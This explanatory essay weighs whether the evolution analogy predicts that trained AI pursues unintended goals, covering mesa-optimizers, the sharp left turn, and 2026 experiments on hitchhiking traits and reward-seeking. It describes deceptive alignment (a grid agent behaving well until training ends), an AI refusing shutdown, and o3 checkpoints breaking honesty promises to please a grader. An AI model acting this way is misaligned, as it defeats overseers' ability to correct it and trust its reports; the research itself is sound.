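Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that imitating text resembles animal learning at all. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that animals learn by acting and finding out what happens, and that nobody shows a squirrel the correct movements. A language model learns what a person would probably write next, not what will happen if it acts. Sutton thinks even infants mostly try things out rather than imitate.

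Sutton's description fits pretraining better than it fits modern training as a whole, because a model rewarded for right answers to mathematics problems is learning from the results of its own actions. However, a squirrel keeps learning all its life, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. People also learn a great deal by imitation, including language, so Sutton's point is stronger for squirrels than for humans.

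### What any selection by results has in common

People who compare training with evolution can reply that it matters little which match is right. In every version, a process keeps changes that lead to good results, and it can do so without understanding what it is building.

Arthur gives a general form of this idea, which he calls cumulative selection. It requires features that vary, some states that last longer than others, and new states that resemble recent ones. Suppose a lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and someone spins them at random once a second. Finding one particular phrase would take about 10^25 years. If each correct letter stayed in place, it would take about ten minutes. The example has only one lock, so cumulative selection doesn't require a population or reproduction.

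Arthur counts gradient descent as another case, because weights far from a good solution change quickly and weights near one change slowly. He admits that its steps are not purely random, and compares this to selective breeding. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder chooses the parents but does not direct the mutations. Gradient descent still shares an important feature with selection, since the loss usually scores only a network's outputs, even though gradient descent uses the network's internals to calculate each step.

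The evolved and trained networks drew the same butterfly in different ways, so good results do not show how a system works inside. Pope and Byrnes cannot avoid this limitation by comparing training to within-lifetime learning instead of evolution, because it applies there too. A child who has learned to apologize may regret hurting people or may only want to avoid punishment, and the apology can sound the same either way.

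But the reply doesn't show which internals a process will tend to produce. That depends on details the reply leaves out, including the starting point, the step size and the training data. Anyone who predicts a model's motives from the human case needs a further argument that those details would lead to a similar outcome.

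## Does the human case show that AI models will want something other than what they were trained for?

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who mostly want other things. Some AI safety researchers expect AI training to turn out the same way, producing models that pursue goals other than their training objective. Researchers call this inner misalignment. For example, developers who reward a model for being helpful might get one with a different goal that happened to make it helpful during training.

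### Three versions of the argument

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for better weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, and the network's objective can differ from that of gradient descent.

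They illustrate this with humans, whose brains can make plans that selection never favoured, such as having no children. They present the comparison only as "an evocative analogy" that also shows, to some extent, that such a mismatch can happen.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce a network that searches. They measure the work of finding good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose training can do P bits of work, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Training can tune the network for each situation separately, or it can use f(x) bits to build a general ability to search, which then does x bits of work in every situation. If the remaining bits are divided evenly among the situations, each one gets a total of (P − f(x))/N + x bits.

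For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and adding a search ability uses 400 of them but provides 20 bits in every kind of situation. With ten kinds, tuning alone provides 100 bits for each, while tuning plus search provides only 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds, tuning alone provides 10 bits for each, while tuning plus search provides 6 + 20 = 26. So varied environments favour networks that do their own search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications.

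Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, also predicted a "sharp left turn" as AI becomes more capable, when an AI starts to master fields such as physics and bioengineering far beyond its training, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. He compares this mainly to humans, who kept much the same motives when they became able to reason about genetic fitness.

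Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training on almost any of them makes a system more competent. He sees no comparable pull towards the goals its developers prefer, because competence is useful for almost any goal.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of its examples, retold in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is the taste for sweetness. Liking sweet food once led people to energy, but they later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

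Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from an AI that developers reward when people express approval. Given enough power, it might drug people so that they express happiness. Or it might want something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, and it produced brains that make plans.
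2. Those brains pursue proxies for fitness, such as sweet food and sex, rather than fitness itself.
3. When people gained new options, such as sucralose and contraception, pursuing the proxies no longer served fitness as well.
4. AI training is similar in the way that matters, because it rewards behaviour without settling which goals produce that behaviour.
5. A sufficiently capable AI will also gain options that it did not have in training.
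6. Therefore, it will pursue something other than its training objective, with results its developers did not want.

The weak conclusion from the human case is that training does not guarantee the intended goal, and the strong one is that training will almost surely miss it. Hubinger and colleagues defended only the weak conclusion in 2019, writing that misaligned optimizers might turn out to be easy or very difficult to deal with. Soares expects alignment to fail by default, but considers it a normal scientific problem that people could solve if enough of them worked on it.

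Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). The philosopher Will MacAskill and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris both think the book fails to justify this conclusion. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10%, and Shlegeris is less optimistic. Both consider the risk serious but think a takeover is less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

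One defender of the book replies that its strong conclusion doesn't rest on evolution alone. On this reading, the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. It then adds that some complications are hard to notice and hard to fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. This is a fair account of the argument, but it means the strong conclusion could be wrong even if the comparison with evolution is sound.

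### How far did selection miss?

People mostly don't aim to spread their genes, even when doing so is cheap. The book's online supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, reports an informal poll about an imaginary offer. For one dollar, a million children would each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. Together they would carry as much of the respondent's DNA as tens of thousands of ordinary children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused, and only 30% accepted at $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

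Many people do care about having children, which suggests that selection came fairly close to making people want what it selected for. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that an AI that cared about humans to the same extent might still not be good enough, because small mismatches grow once a system has the power to get what it wants. For example, our ancestors' liking for sweetness led them to the same fruit as their need for energy, and the two became easy to separate only when people could manufacture sweeteners.

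Critics also dispute how unpredictable the result was. The book claims that nobody could easily have foreseen ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Falk Lieder replies, in a comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, that these tastes were predictable. Another critic imagines an anthropologist observing humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist could have identified empathy, parental love and a desire for revenge, and correctly predicted that these would last, but would not have said that people were trying to have as many babies as possible.

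Both criticisms assume that the observer can identify the actual drives. Someone who knew that people liked sweetness itself could predict that they would enjoy a calorie-free sweetener, while someone who thought people wanted energy would expect them to find it pointless. AI developers can observe a model's behaviour in detail, but they often cannot tell which of several drives causes it.

### Many goals fit the same training

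The comparison with AI depends on the claim that good behaviour in training doesn't show which goal a model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first will go to a door and the second to a red object.

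More data doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An observer can tell from the delay that the reward is for light, not for pressing the button. But training that selects agents only by what they do can't distinguish one that wants light from one that wants to press buttons, because both press the button as often as they can.

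Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training might favour proxies because acting on them takes less thought. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce their chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids it. A system may also learn proxies first, because it has to learn how its actions affect sweet food before it can benefit from learning how sweet food affects fitness.

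These arguments show that unintended goals are possible and give some reason to expect them, but they don't show how often training will produce them. Infinitely many rules fit any finite list of correct sums, but a network trained on such a list may still add new numbers correctly. The rule it learns depends on its design and training data, and the same should be true of goals.

### What can a single case show?

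Soares calls humans the "one real example" of how general intelligence develops. One example can refute a universal claim, so humans are a counterexample to the view that a capable system will adopt its training objective by default, perhaps because that is the simplest goal that fits.

One example provides much less evidence about how often something happens than about whether it can happen. Suppose someone initially considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then sees one failure. A standard formula gives the next case a two-thirds chance of failing. That is far from "almost certainly", and it assumes that the next case resembles the first. AI training differs from natural selection in many ways, as Pope and others point out, so even two-thirds may be too confident.

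The mismatch remains under Pope's preferred comparison, learning within a lifetime. As one participant in the debate notes, people's values also differ from what would maximize the reward signals in their own brains. For example, a parent may refuse a drug that would make them blissfully indifferent to their children. The mismatch therefore looks less peculiar to genes, but the outcome also looks less bad, because the parent still cares about something most people consider worth caring about.

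Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, asks whether the human case adds anything to the general point about red doors, which already implies that training does not settle what goals a model will have. Someone who accepts that point should not be surprised that people care about things other than their genes, so learning this should not make them much more worried about AI. Garfinkel even thinks that humans who cared only about genetic fitness would probably be a more worrying precedent for AI.

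Garfinkel prefers to ask how particular human motives have carried over to modern life. Killing people at random usually hurt an ancestor's chances of surviving and reproducing, because others killed or shunned the killer. But killing sometimes helped, and on high estimates there was about one killing for every four ancestors. Most people today are still strongly averse to murder. This precedent is moderately reassuring about AI systems trained not to murder, and Garfinkel gives it a B-minus. The aversion fails when incentives are strong enough, a few people barely have it, and it is weaker for new methods, such as drone strikes, than for killing someone with a rock.

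One AI safety researcher replied that even this is too reassuring, because AI systems will not face the situations that shaped human motives. The researcher agreed, however, that the human case is weak evidence for anyone who already accepts the general point, and suggested testing language models instead. Researchers know far more about what a model was trained on than about how human ancestors lived.

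Garfinkel's objection seems right about how much the human case should change our beliefs. The human case illustrates the general point vividly and rules out the most optimistic view, but most of the support for the weak conclusion comes from the general point.

### Does knowing the objective help?

Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection had no such concept to turn into a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that early humans could not infer from what they saw that DNA existed, so a desire to spread it would have required the genome to specify an innate model of DNA. A desire for food requires much less, because people can see and taste food.

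A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before developers start to reward it. A summary of Quintin Pope's position under *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes this point. If a model already has concepts such as honesty and kindness, later training may only have to connect its behaviour to them.

Soares replies that people now understand genetic fitness and still don't adopt it as their goal. They want more accurate beliefs, but they don't want to stop enjoying good meals and start eating only to reproduce. He expects AI models to treat their developers' objectives similarly.

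This reply shows that learning about an objective later does not make a mind adopt it, but the objection was about having the concept during training. People have understood genetics for so short a time that selection has had almost no chance to favour those who deliberately plan to spread their genes. A model, by contrast, has concepts of honesty and kindness throughout its post-training, while developers are still changing its weights.

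A better reply uses the example of grandchildren. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, and the number of surviving grandchildren tracks fitness fairly well. If having the concept were enough, selection should have produced people who wanted as many grandchildren as possible above all else. One participant in the debate reports preferring the thought of a couple of grandchildren to none, but disliking the thought of 100. Comfort, curiosity and status influence this person's daily life much more than the desire for grandchildren does.

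Natural selection may have failed to make humans want to maximize their descendants because it can change a brain only through the genome, and genes have difficulty connecting a drive to a concept that the brain has yet to learn. This limit doesn't apply to AI, since gradient descent directly changes the weights that the model uses to represent the concept. Another possible reason does apply to AI. Working out how every action affects the number of grandchildren takes time and intelligence, so people with simpler desires may have had more grandchildren.

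Even if a model understands its developers' aims perfectly, it may not share them. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalizing an objective, which makes it the system's own goal, from modelling it, which only adds it to what the system knows. A salesperson who knows exactly what a customer wants can use that knowledge to serve the customer or to cheat them. They also describe a third possibility, in which the system's goal is to pursue the objective as it has modelled it. Understanding therefore makes it easier for training to find the intended goal, which is an advantage over natural selection, but it also makes it easier for a system with other goals to act as if it had the intended one.

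### Can developers correct what evolution could not?

Pope points out that ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against a taste for it. Developers can anticipate such cases and penalize a model for unwanted behaviour. MacAskill adds that they can test a model in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in fine detail, look inside it to some extent, and train against any general desire for power. Soares grants that people who can foresee problems have a better chance than natural selection did, but he is not hopeful about the current proposals.

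For these reasons, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders have a result in mind and can reject animals that turn out badly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a programme for breeding people for friendliness, run at every stage by the smartest friendly people alive at the time. He thought it would plausibly keep working until the people it produced were far more capable than anyone today.

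A critic replies that the breeding comparison leaves out what happens when a chatbot acquires real power. It will then have many more ways to get what it wants, and developers cannot safely test what it will do. They could give it power gradually, but a disloyal model could wait until it had enough to act against them. They could stage a fake opportunity to take over, but a capable model might not believe it was real.

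Correction also depends on the model's faults being visible. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only to avoid modification. In their example, a simple agent makes five trips across a grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent knows that the developers will correct it only during the first two trips. If it goes to B during training, the developers change its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the remaining three. The agent therefore reaches B more often if it behaves as the developers want until training is over.

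This requires the system to care about what happens after its next modification, know that training is pushing it towards a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. If these conditions hold, rewarding good behaviour no longer does much to change its goal, because the system is already behaving well.

Developers have a large advantage over natural selection for faults they can see. Their advantage is smaller for goals that affect behaviour only when a model has power or believes nobody is watching. Tools that examine a model's internals could help with these goals, because they don't rely on its behaviour alone.

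### Will abilities outrun goals?

Soares illustrates the sharp left turn with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains its AI on moral questions and teaches it to accept being shut down by having it let certain characters remove it from video games. This goes well, so the team concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable. Its training against wishful thinking still holds, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but it no longer accepts being shut down, because a system that no longer exists can't achieve most goals.

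Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown, whether it became capable in a week or over ten years. But with slow progress, developers would have more chances to notice the system becoming less willing to be shut down. Pope argues that human progress became rapid because culture began to preserve what brains had always learned and then lost. This explanation gives some reason to doubt that AI will make the same kind of jump.

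Others have argued, against Soares, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. Steven Byrnes reviews both positions in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. An AI that learns and acts largely on its own could go far beyond anything its developers have checked, while close supervision lets them keep correcting it. He suggests some approaches that might work but is mostly pessimistic.

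### Why well-behaved models have not settled the question

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, now works at the AI company Anthropic. In November 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, though he thinks the comparison is close. But he remains very worried about future models.

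Part of his reason is that people can still check what models do. This will become harder when models do things that are too complex for people to understand. He also compares three ways in which a model could come to have bad goals, with the chance he gave each in early 2024 of being a catastrophic problem:

| Source of the bad goals | Chance given in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
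| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, since larger models have remained predictors of text |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a harmful character the model learned to imitate | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | The most concerning, and not yet meaningfully encountered |

The last of these is closest to the 2019 argument. Running a company for years, for example, rewards gathering resources and influence. Hubinger thinks that enough training on such tasks would probably produce systems with long-term goals of their own, and that most of those systems would pretend to be aligned to keep their goals.

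In the Transformer article *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, likewise said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman. David Dalrymple, a more hopeful researcher quoted in the same article, finds current models more aligned than he had expected, but his range for the risk of human extinction from AI still starts at 5%.

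Yudkowsky and Soares give less weight to good behaviour. Their supplement compares a helpful chatbot to an AI that paints a barn red. That AI might care about the barn, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks. Early humans also did what selection favoured, since they reproduced. Good behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a model wants what it was trained for, but it is still evidence, because fewer alternative goals fit a model that behaves well in many unfamiliar situations.

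### What each side predicts

The two sides seldom set out their predictions together, but their arguments imply different results for trained models:

| Situation | If the human case is a good guide | If its critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals that coincided in training come apart | Models often pursue the unintended one | Models that understand the intended one usually pursue it |
| Models understand their developers' aims better | Their motives improve much less than their understanding | Their behaviour in new situations improves too |
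| Developers train away a fault | It remains in situations that training did not cover, or models hide it | The correction carries over to most new situations |
| Models believe that nobody is watching | They behave noticeably worse | They behave about the same |
| Developers use more reinforcement learning on long tasks | Models increasingly seek power and conceal it | Developers can keep such behaviour rare |

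A few clear failures would support the weak conclusion, but supporting the strong one would take failures that persist when developers try hard to prevent them, and that remain or get worse as models become more capable.

Soares wrote in 2022 that a model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way on this question, and that most of the early warnings he expected had already appeared. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models that reach certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, although he couldn't specify those levels in advance. Hubinger's version of the argument is easier to test. He proposes creating models with hidden bad goals, including through reinforcement learning on long tasks, to find out how such goals arise and whether developers can detect and remove them.

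## What do experiments on trained models show about the comparison?

The agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors was a thought experiment, but in 2022 Langosco and colleagues reported a real agent with the same kind of fault. They trained it in a simple video game, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that just ran right therefore earned as much reward as one that tried to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run to the end of the level anyway.

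*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a similar case in medicine, where a network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. These cases confirm that training can produce a proxy in practice, but they are a poor guide to language models because neither network had any representation of what its developers wanted. Several experiments in 2026 used language models instead, some of which represent their developers' aims quite accurately.

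### Traits that spread although nobody rewards them

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations, many of the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can change a model in the same way. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training makes it more or less common by shifting probability between outputs that have it and outputs that lack it.

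Their other example is the long-tailed widowbird, whose males grow tail feathers about half a metre long. Soubki and colleagues treat the long tail as a sign of fitness that does not itself lead to more descendants. But in the experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully. The long tail probably helps males reproduce, so the foxes' ears are the better example of a hitchhiker.

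To describe hitchhiking mathematically, they apply the Price equation to a model's policy. The population consists of all possible pairs of an input and an output. Each pair has a trait score, s, which might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The place of fitness goes to ω, the pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. An answer that goes from 10% to 11% has an ω of 1.1. Because probabilities add up to one both before and after the step, the average of ω is always 1, and there is no need to divide by mean fitness. The equation becomes:

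Change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The first part is selection, as before. The second part, transmission, covers changes in the pairs' own trait scores. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Training can change how the network represents a concept, though, so transmission may not be zero for a trait inside the network.

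Soubki and colleagues first tried this on a policy that was a table of 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its reward and a separate trait that the reward ignored. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how it correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every run. If none of the answers had the trait, training could not create it, just as selection could not increase the share of type C when no individual had its genes.

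### Following wrong hints

The second test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model with about half a billion weights. It answered four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a condition without hints, each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The researchers varied how often this hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they agreed with the hint. Each model trained for 100 steps on a total of 1,600 questions, and the researchers ran every condition three times.

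A simplified calculation shows what selection should do here. Suppose the model starts by guessing, so it follows the hint 25% of the time. A training step then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.3 and of each wrong answer by 0.9. If 75% of the hints are right, the model now follows hints 0.75 × 32.5% + 0.25 × 22.5% = 30% of the time. The Price equation gives the same rise of five percentage points, because E(ωs) − E(ω)E(s) = 0.30 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.05.

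The researchers gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested a different wrong one. A model that ignored hints would score zero.

| How often training hints were right | Calculated change in hint-following after one step | Effect of wrong hints after the real training |
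|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.5 points | Near zero |
| 25% | 0 | Near zero |
| 50% | +2.5 points | The model followed almost every wrong hint |
| 75% | +5 points | The model followed almost every wrong hint |
| 90% | +6.5 points | The model followed almost every wrong hint |

The dividing line makes sense because, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. A hint that is right half the time doubles the chance of a correct answer for a model that cannot do the sum.

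Hint-following is therefore a different kind of hitchhiker from the foxes' floppy ears. The ears did nothing to make a fox tame, but following a hint earned reward whenever the hint was right. In this respect, hint-following is more like the taste for sweetness. In the 50% condition, the hint was wrong in half of the training questions. Training penalised following it in all of those cases, yet the models still learned to do it, even though a model that worked out every sum would have earned more reward. One likely reason is that copying a letter from the prompt is much easier than arithmetic, which fits the earlier argument that training favours proxies when acting on them takes less thought.

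The calculation leaves out the fact that the network uses the same weights for every question. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each question, training would make the model *less* likely to follow wrong hints on the training questions, since following them was never rewarded there, and it would have no effect on new questions. The real network became more likely to follow wrong hints, because rewarding it for choosing the suggested option when the hint was right made it choose the suggested option everywhere.

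The Price equation's estimate of the final change was still within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 would mean that the hint completely determined the answer. But the researchers calculated ω by running the updated network on the test questions, so ω already included the effect of the shared weights. Hint-following never earned a reward on those questions, yet its covariance with ω was positive. The equation measures how much the trait spread through changes in probability, but it does not explain why training on one set of questions made hint-following more likely on another.

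### Features inside the network

A trait does not have to be visible in the output. In a third test, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on arithmetic word problems and applied a sparse autoencoder to its twelfth layer during training. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once.

The researchers chose 15 of 32,768 features to follow over 20 training steps. Before training, five tended to be active in correct answers, five in wrong answers, and five had almost no connection with correctness. The researchers did not try to interpret the features. They trained only the layers after the twelfth, so that a given answer would always activate the features to the same degree. This made the transmission term of the equation zero.

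The features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. The neutral features mostly stayed close to their starting levels. The estimates from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes from step to step.

That close fit was to be expected, because the Price equation is true by definition. A poor fit would have meant too few samples or a mistake. The more informative result is that a feature's connection with reward before training indicated which way the feature would move, because the equation does not guarantee that this connection will last. The connection did not indicate how far the feature would move. Most features levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's answers continued to improve.

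Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains changes that have already happened and cannot forecast a training run. They recommend using it to check for unwanted traits throughout training, and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when such a trait is spreading. Tracking internal traits would be harder in practice than in their test because developers normally train all the layers, so a feature may stop corresponding to the same concept.

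### Models that aim at the grader

Just as a hint is a proxy for the right answer, a high score from a model's grader can be a proxy for what developers want. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a program that checks code. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

This is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with four cases:

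| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a coding task without thinking about how it will be scored | Considers faking the test results but decides that a grader would probably notice |
| Behaves in an unintended way | A game-playing boat goes round in circles because this scores points | Fakes the test results because this would score higher |

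The two models in the top row produce the same honest code. An observer who saw only the code could not tell them apart, and a training process that rewards only the code would reward them equally.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They write two sets of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed.
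2. They train one copy of the model on each set, so that each copy comes to believe what it has read.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

A model that cares about its developers' wishes should be more honest after the first set, and a reward-seeker should be more honest after the second. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

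The researchers applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant only to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

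| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. This is what one would expect from a model that assumed finishing the task would be rewarded, and learning otherwise made it almost always honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model much more honest than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect whichever side the documents said favoured it. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

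They also tested three habits of coding style, such as using double quotation marks, on 14 coding tasks. On average, the late checkpoints again favored the grader over users or developers more than the early ones did, although the trend varied by task. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the gap changed comparatively little during training. This serves as a control, because if reinforcement learning had just made the model more responsive to anything it read, these gaps should have grown as well.

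Teaching a model to cheat seems to have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Some of the o3 checkpoints' written reasoning fits these results. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted as the grader would want in 39 to 42%. Someone relying on a model's written reasoning would therefore probably miss some cases of reward-seeking.

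The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a first attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with automatic checks makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking. It does not refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained and how much they are likely to know about graders.

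### Which training pressures make a trait spread?

If reward-seeking grew in o3 but not in Olmo 3, developers could not use the Price equation to find out why. It gives the total change due to selection, and many different features of the training could produce the same total.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for this problem. Like Soubki and colleagues, they study how common a trait is among a model's outputs and why that changes during reinforcement learning. They aim to measure each training pressure that drives the change, so that developers can address the cause of a harmful trait. They tested the framework on several models and several reinforcement learning setups.

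The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. To see why this could happen, suppose training consists of 1,000 steps, and each step in which a strategy earns extra reward multiplies the odds of the model using it by 1.005. Two strategies start at 1%. One is a trick that works in only one environment, and the other is to work out what the grader rewards and do that.

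With a single environment, both strategies benefit from all 1,000 steps, and the odds of each against the model's ordinary behaviour grow about 147-fold. With ten environments that share the steps equally, the general strategy still benefits from all 1,000 steps, but the trick benefits from only 100, so its odds grow about 1.6-fold. If each strategy competed only with ordinary behaviour, the trick would end at about 1.6% and the general strategy at about 60%.

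The multiplication is the same as in natural selection, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that what a network learns in one environment carries over to the other nine. If nothing carried over, the network would have to learn to work out what the grader wants ten separate times, and this ability would have no advantage over the tricks. Hubinger and colleagues' earlier calculation about search has the same structure, in that a general ability became advantageous once there were enough different situations.

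The prediction is a problem for developers because they usually correct a bad proxy by making training more varied. Langosco's agent would probably have learned to seek the coin if the coin had appeared in many different places. More variety removes proxies that fail in some of the training environments, but the grader's approval predicts reward in all of them. Højmark and colleagues warn for this reason that widening the range of training tasks may not be enough. Their results do not test the prediction, since they compared earlier and later stages of one run rather than varied training with uniform training.

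The calculation with ten environments also assumes that each strategy's advantage stays the same throughout training. This may not hold, since the internal features in Soubki and colleagues' test levelled off while the model was still improving.

### Rewarding good traits

Training can also spread traits that developers want. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. They compared these models with others trained with the same amount of computation. The models rewarded for these traits did better on over 80% of the more than 50 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour.

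OpenAI has not published the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own data and attempted a replication. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The rewarded traits improved in fields outside the training, and the model did better on general tests of alignment. It also maintained its good behaviour better under prompts designed to make it play a harmful character.

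Results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room for improvement. Both explanations are plausible, but the results still show that the same reward can have quite different effects on different networks.

These experiments fit the critics' side of the debate about the human case. Soares expected good behaviour to be less likely to carry over to new situations than ability, but in these experiments good behaviour carried over quite widely. However, none of the tests gave a model the kind of power that Soares has in mind. A reward-seeker would also score highly if it recognised the tests and correctly guessed what they rewarded.

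### Selection and generalisation

In all the experiments, selection explains only part of what happened:

| Experiment | What selection explains | What depends on how the network generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 8,192 pairs | The whole change in the trait | Nothing, because the table stored every pair separately |
| Arithmetic hints | Why models came to use hints that were right at least half the time | Why they also followed hints on new questions where the hint was always wrong |
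| Stages of o3 | Why a habit of anticipating the grader could grow if it earned more reward | Why the model applied this habit to preferences it had learned only from documents |
| Good traits | Why the traits grew in the situations used for training | Why they spread to other fields, and did so more in some models than in others |

The entry for o3 is partly a guess, because nobody measured whether anticipating the grader earned the model more reward during training. The same growth could instead come from a general improvement in reasoning, which may make a model better at thinking about graders even if that habit brings no extra reward of its own.

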